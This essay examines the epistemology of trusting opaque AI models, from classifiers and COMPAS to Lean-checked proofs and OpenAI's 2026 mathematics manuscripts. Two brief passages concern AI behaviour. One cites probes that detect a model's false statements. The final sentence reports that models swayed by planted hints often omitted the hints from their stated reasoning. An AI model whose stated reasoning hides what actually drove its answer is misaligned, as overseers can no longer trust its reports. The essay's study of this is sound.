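Safety is harder to apply when a shortcut nearly always works. Suppose a model tells gulls from warblers by checking for water in the background. Vandenburgh counts its correct answers as unsafe, because it would call a warbler a gull if the warbler were in front of the same water. But warblers may rarely be there, and when he discusses deliberate attacks on a model, he says that unlikely situations are too distant to matter. It isn't obvious why this unlikely case should count as close. He acknowledges that it is hard to model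 how animals and backgrounds combine, and he offers no general measure of distance. The safety condition is therefore more useful for choosing which tests to run than for settling disputed cases.

### Which patients count?

A success rate is always relative to a set of cases, and there are many sets to choose from. The generality problem for reliabilism arises because any single belief results from many types of process at once.

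Suppose the lesion classifier is right about 96% of 9,000 photographs from one clinic and 62% of 1,000 photographs from another. Its overall accuracy is 92.6%, but a patient at the second clinic should care more about the 62%. She is also over seventy, has dark skin, and had her photograph taken with an old camera. Adding details like these defines smaller and smaller groups, each with its own success rate, until the group contains only her and the rate is either 0% or 100%.

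The choice affects whether a correct output counts as knowledge. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid-19 detector that mistakes SARS for Covid-19. This hardly matters where SARS is rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because it could easily have been testing a patient with SARS. He suggests that a possibility is close if it is likely enough given the output and the local mix of patients. Safety then becomes much like local reliability, and people still have to decide what counts as local.

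Animals have similar problems. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This method is reliable in a landscape without oil, but oil polarises light even more strongly than water does, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Medical software may likewise be reliable in one country and unreliable in another, as Durán (2025) argued in a preprint of *Beyond transparency*. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. This shows that results from American hospitals were a poor guide to what the system would do elsewhere, though it wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with doctors.

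Reliabilism has no general rule for choosing the right population. Interpretability doesn't supply one, but it can make the choice less arbitrary. If it shows that the lesion classifier responds to rulers, testers should compare the classifier's success on photographs with and without rulers, which they would otherwise have had little reason to do. If they also find that the camera's colour balance makes no difference, they can stop worrying about the old camera.

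### Instruments and experts

People already rely on instruments and experts they don't understand, such as thermometers and mathematicians. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists' reliance on deep learning can't rest on any of the familiar grounds for such reliance.

He begins with a model's record on test data. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Many fields also have events that are individually rare but collectively common, so no test set contains enough of them. Scientists who can't interpret the networks have trouble telling which one learned a pattern that will hold.

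Trust in an instrument can rest on more than its good record. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, which frees others, until there is a measurable charge. At the right voltage, this is physically necessary. The user need not understand the physics. Galileo improved his telescopes when nobody had an adequate theory of refraction. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but mathematicians can justify the principles behind it. Duede argues that a neural network belongs to neither group, because no physical law connects its output to the world as expansion connects the mercury in a thermometer to temperature, and because we know how the network multiplies and adds but not what principles its trained weights implement.

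Scientists can work out the limits of a network to some extent by testing it, as people did with early telescopes. The height of a mercury column changes smoothly with one quantity, so a few measurements are good evidence of the values in between. But researchers have changed image classifiers' answers by altering a single pixel, so a few successful tests are much weaker evidence of what a classifier will do with the next photograph.

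Duede distinguishes the reasons that support an expert's claim from higher-order reasons to trust the expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may believe the theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These higher-order reasons are good only because the proof exists and somebody can evaluate it. Even if there are reasons for a network's outputs, nobody can evaluate them. Methods like LIME estimate how the output would change if the input changed, which isn't how scientists examine a colleague's argument.

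This account fits mathematicians better than it fits chick sexers. Hatcheries could rely on chick sexers because the sexers had a record of success, the setting hardly changed, and hatcheries could check the sexers' judgments once the birds had grown. People could rely on a network in a similar way where those conditions hold, and Duede himself says that opacity doesn't matter when scientists can verify an output independently.

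Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds, which come partly from treating the model itself as an object of experiment. In 2022, he described interpretability methods as local, meaning they explain responses to particular inputs without revealing general rules. The two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, described in more recent work, are an exception because together they amount to a general procedure. If scientists had a similar account of a tumour classifier, they could evaluate its principles much as they evaluate those of a simulation, and predict where it would fail.

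### Can a language model testify?

A language model produces sentences, so believing it seems more like believing a person than like reading a thermometer. In philosophy, testimony means telling somebody something, and most of what anyone knows about history or distant places comes from it. Billy Wheeler has argued that people can receive testimony from artificial systems. Vandenburgh sees a resemblance between relying on an algorithm and relying on testimony, since in both cases the source's reasoning is complex and hidden, but he notes that an algorithm can't be held accountable for its conclusions as a speaker can.

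The disagreement is partly about what testimony is. A model can testify if testimony only requires a generally reliable source to put information into words, but not if the speaker must also answer for what she says, as Brandom's doctor does. On the first account, reliabilism gives the conditions for believing the model. Duede describes a parallel dispute about trust. Some philosophers reserve trust for those who can take responsibility, a view Koskinen discusses, while C. Thi Nguyen considers it an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. For Duede, the dispute matters less in science, because a scientific claim depends on the evidence for it and not on the speaker's character.

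A compromise would be that a model passes on the testimony of the people who wrote its training text. This works quite well for "Paris is the capital of France", which many people have written, but not for a sentence the model has put together from fragments and nobody has asserted. A reader usually can't tell from the wording which kind they are reading. Vandenburgh thinks we shouldn't trust a person who says things they know to be true 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and equally fluent when it is wrong leaves its user in a similar position, even though it doesn't intend to deceive.

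We also want to know whether a human speaker is sincere, and interpretability could offer a partial substitute for judging sincerity in a model. When researchers instructed a model to give the opposite answer, propositional probes could still recover who lived where from its activations. Such a check might show that a statement differs from what the model represents, but the user would still need evidence that the model is reliable on the subject, because the representation itself could be false.

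### Decisions that need reasons

An output may be accurate enough to believe but still be a poor basis for a decision about someone's life. Smart and colleagues accept that reliabilism can justify believing an opaque model, and that many demands for explanation are therefore misplaced. But they argue that some decisions also need a moral justification, which reliability can't provide.

Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of committing another crime. Officials use the score when they decide whom to release. As Smart and colleagues note, COMPAS actually predicts whether the police will arrest someone again, which is different because the police sometimes arrest innocent people and fail to arrest guilty ones. Even a perfect prediction of arrests could therefore be unfair to a prisoner whose neighbourhood has more police.

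Smart and colleagues say that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and that someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner can't argue with a risk score or tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The model may establish what proportion of 10,000 similar prisoners were arrested again, but not why this prisoner would be. The Blue Bus company could make much the same complaint about being held liable because of its share of the traffic. Smart and colleagues conclude that institutions should surround such models with human procedures, which they call a moral wrapper, so that people can contest an output and hold someone responsible for using it.

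They attribute part of the problem to the model's opacity, but a decision can be open to challenge even if nobody can interpret it. For example, a court could hold a hearing at which a judge is free to reject a program's score, although nobody understands how the program calculated it. Transparency also doesn't guarantee that a decision can be challenged. A score that adds one point for each previous arrest would be completely transparent, but a prisoner could do nothing about it if officials had to follow it.

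Interpretability can still help a prisoner see what to challenge. Suppose his score is high because the program has counted the arrest of another man with the same name. Even if the program is right about 95% of prisoners and the judge is willing to listen, the prisoner won't know to point out the mistake unless someone can tell him that the arrest affected his score.

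## What changes when an output can be checked without interpreting the model?

If a neural network outputs 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, regardless of how the network found them. But nobody can check a prisoner's risk score when officials use it, because nobody yet knows what he will do.

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists often use opaque networks in this way. He relies on Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give grounds for accepting them. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to support it with experiments, and once she has, its origin in a dream is no objection to it. Duede thinks a network's opacity matters when scientists treat its output as a finding, but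 not when the output only suggests where to look.

### Knots and aftershocks

Duede's first case is a 2021 study of knots by Alex Davies and colleagues. To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a property that stays the same however someone deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, and others, such as one called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds but had only a vague idea of what it might be. They proceeded as follows:

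1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.
2. They measured how sensitive the network's error L was to each input xᵢ, by averaging |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the training examples. Three inputs stood out.
3. They combined those three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.
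4. They constructed knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved the result.

The theorem says that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K in a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two more geometric invariants. The proof does not mention the network, so a mathematician who doubts the theorem has no reason to ask how the network worked.

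One could object that the second step interprets the network. Duede replies that people already understood the inputs, and that the researchers could have found the same three by trying different combinations. He is right that the theorem doesn't depend on this step, but the step did show what the network relied on and gave the mathematicians their conjecture. Interpretability can evidently help people discover a result that they then justify without it, as it did when symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network.

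In the second case, from 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict which small blocks of ground would have an aftershock within a year of a large earthquake. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They then compared the network's predictions with the distribution of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can put these quantities into a theory and test it without the network.

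This justification is weaker than a proof. The revised theory has to fit the rest of physics and predict aftershocks, preferably of earthquakes not used in the search. It is also doubtful that the discovery needed an opaque model. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a single unit with two adjustable numbers predicted the aftershocks as well as the whole network did. Their result makes the network less impressive but, as Duede's view would lead us to expect, it doesn't count against the theory.

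### A proof that nobody can survey

People wrote the proof in the knot study, but computers have carried out parts of other proofs, most famously that of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a mechanical check of 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines), which took a supercomputer over a month. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), nobody has yet produced a proof of the theorem that a person could check without a computer.

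Philosophers have traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation or experiment. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that knowledge of the four-colour theorem is an exception, because it depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true outputs, which only experience can support. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought this was nothing new, because mathematics had always been empirical in some sense.

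Tyler Burge disagreed with all of them in 1998. A mathematician writing a proof may use a lemma because she remembers proving it that morning. She doesn't test her memory first or include a premise about its reliability in her paper. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that the same goes for a computer that carries out human reasoning. A thermometer is different because trusting one involves more than reasoning.

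Duede and Davey side with Burge, on the condition that the computer's work is mathematically transparent. Appel and Haken's program met this condition because Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which graph it was checking and which step it had reached, and they would have taken the same steps themselves. Engineers and programmers had to test the machine first, but Duede and Davey don't count those tests as part of the justification for the theorem. I suspect Tymoczko would reply that without the tests, nobody would have been justified in assuming that the machine was doing the intended reasoning. A reliabilist doesn't need to settle this dispute, since the program was reliable either way.

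The transparency condition excludes neural networks. Duede and Davey imagine one that has learned to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, has never made a mistake in testing, and approves all 1,834 graphs. They say this would be strong inductive evidence for the four-colour theorem but would not give anyone a priori knowledge of it, because nobody knows what reasoning, if any, the network used. If the network instead rejected one graph, and a mathematician confirmed by hand that it was a counterexample, she would know that the theorem was false.

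Cap sets are a similar case. Here, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues had a language model write programs to construct cap sets. Another program scored the results, and the researchers gave successful programs back to the model to improve. This produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. For any two points, only one third point would complete a forbidden triple, so a checker only has to confirm that this point is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. This proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest.

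### What a proof checker checks

A language model might also produce a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Duede and Davey propose having the model write the proof in a formal language, so that a second program, a proof checker, can confirm that it starts from accepted axioms and that every step follows by a permitted rule. A person would check a proof the same way, but far more slowly, so the checker can be transparent even though the model is not. Duede and Davey conclude that people can gain a priori knowledge of a theorem from the checker even when they can neither read the proof nor understand how the model found it.

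Lean is a programming language with a proof checker. A user writes the definitions, the theorem's statement and the proof as code, and if Lean accepts the code, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. But Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. It would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. In Lean's main mathematical library, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, so a formula can hold there in cases where a mathematician would call it meaningless.

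A formal statement can also be too weak. Suppose a problem asks for all numbers n such that n² − 5n + 6 = 0. A careless translation might say only that 2 and 3 are solutions, leaving out the harder claim that there are no others. Members of the Lean community (2022) found examples of this in a collection of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One complained that it was misleading for someone to say they had solved an Olympiad problem after proving a much weaker version.

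A person therefore still has to specify the proposition. Reading the definitions and the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the code.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. An unreleased model produced the paper, which argues that a solution can blow up in finite time. OpenAI also published Lean code for the result. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper. For example, the Lean versions of intermediate results often impose stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written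 proof is correct.

The theorem may well be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have good grounds for believing the result, but Lean has not confirmed the argument in the paper they are trying to understand.

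### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and about 42% of the main results came with a formalisation in Lean. Mathematicians checking those results mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, while somebody has to follow the argument for the other 58%.

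Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair the proofs.

Mathematicians haven't agreed on a verdict about the remaining 719. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and is most worried about the results that have no Lean proof. It also reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing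 AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had sent it to him. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

Some of the proofs are apparently unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and couldn't make sense of the paper. He could learn from a Lean proof that the result is true, but not why it is true or whether its methods would work on other problems. The four-colour proof was unreadable in a less serious way, because Appel and Haken had devised the strategy and could explain it, even though nobody could follow all the computer's steps.

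OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, and outsiders can check some of them much more fully than others. One is an algorithm that, if it works as claimed, refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a certain kind of puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Running the algorithm on examples could show that it gives correct answers, but no number of examples could show how its running time grows for every larger puzzle, so the claim needs a proof. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version, and that three specialists, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are checking them.

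OpenAI also says that its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists already use. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before anyone else sees it. Until other people can see the proof, they have only the company's word and the model's record to go on, much like a doctor using an opaque diagnostic program.

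### Predicted and measured proteins

Outside mathematics, checking is usually a matter of degree. Duede gives protein folding as an example of a field where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can check a predicted structure by experiment, for instance by growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. But these experiments can take months or years, and biologists use predictions largely to avoid them.

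In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein structures, in which the organisers withheld the experimental structures until the predictions were in. John Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in 2023, using data from X-ray crystallography:

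| | AlphaFold prediction | Experimental structure |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from an experimental structure of the same protein | 1.0 ångström | 0.6 ångströms |
| Average correlation with the X-ray data (1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Two experimental structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal also differ, typically by the 0.6 shown in the table. Some parts of AlphaFold's predictions were wrong despite very high confidence scores. The paper's title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments. This seems right for work such as drug design, where an error of one or two ångströms can matter, but a biologist who only needs the protein's overall shape can often accept the prediction as it is.

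These comparisons can include only proteins whose structures researchers have already determined by experiment. AlphaFold learned from such structures, so its accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on proteins that are hard to study experimentally. Biologists need predictions most for those proteins.

### Black holes

Astronomers can't visit a black hole to see whether they have the right picture. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into something with the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth, but with large gaps. Many different images fit its data, so imaging programs have to add assumptions, for instance about how smooth the image should be. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could still trust opaque machine learning methods for this work under the following conditions:

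- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that the method may introduce.
- They test the method where other methods have already given results, and use it on that kind of case.
- If they take it into new territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first condition can be hard to meet. One network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. But when trained on one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, and its opacity made it hard to find out why.

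Doboszewski and Elder use a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images as their example of good practice. Volunteers had found 1,488 trails left by asteroids, and a network trained on their work found another 2,487 possible trails. Astronomers looked at these and confirmed 1,701 (68%), without needing to know how the network recognised a trail. However, checking the trails a network has found doesn't reveal how many it missed.

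A program called PRIMO used the telescope's 2017 data on the black hole in the galaxy M87 to produce an image about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO had learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany which coarse structures, so it could add details too small for the telescope to resolve. Doboszewski and Elder say that nobody should treat conclusions from these details as reliable, because no independent method can confirm them. PRIMO also relied on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems.

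Doboszewski and Elder are more concerned about the simulations PRIMO learned from than about its opacity. PRIMO is not especially opaque, so interpreting it wouldn't solve the problem. When researchers compared such simulations with eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, none matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran it for longer. The researchers can't tell whether the simulations leave out some physics, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault.

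Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little reason to insist on interpretable machine learning in black hole imaging if researchers can establish its reliability in these ways. I think this is right as long as the checks succeed. For Sagittarius A*, a check failed, and researchers need to understand the simulations to know what to fix. They would face the same problem with an opaque network that disagreed with the other methods. Agreement between methods can also be misleading, since two networks trained on the same simulations might share a mistake.

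### Where the answer came from

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that the owner of a website about the problems didn't know of. Finding them was useful, but nobody could have told by checking the proofs whether GPT-5 had solved the problems itself or found existing solutions.

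The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denies it. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this, because Lean would accept the same proof whoever had thought of it.

Checked results are also weak evidence of how far to trust a model's unchecked results. OpenAI published the manuscripts it considered significant, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. People most need to know how often the model produced a convincing proof that was wrong. A mathematician who has 300 correct proofs but no count of the incorrect ones can't work out how likely the next proof is to be correct.

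A correct result also does not show that the model knew it. In the cap set search, the language model wrote many programs, and a separate program evaluated them. The mathematicians who checked the result know that there is a cap set of 512 points, but it would be odd to say that the language model knew this when it wrote the successful program. The model that wrote the 722 manuscripts may have represented each step of a proof as true and relied on earlier steps to reach later ones, or it may have produced many plausible arguments, some of which happened to be sound. The finished proof could look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to study how the model produced it.

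Little information is currently available about how OpenAI's model produced its results. OpenAI hasn't released the model or published the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even the full reasoning might not show how the model reached its results, since models that changed their answers because of a planted hint often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.
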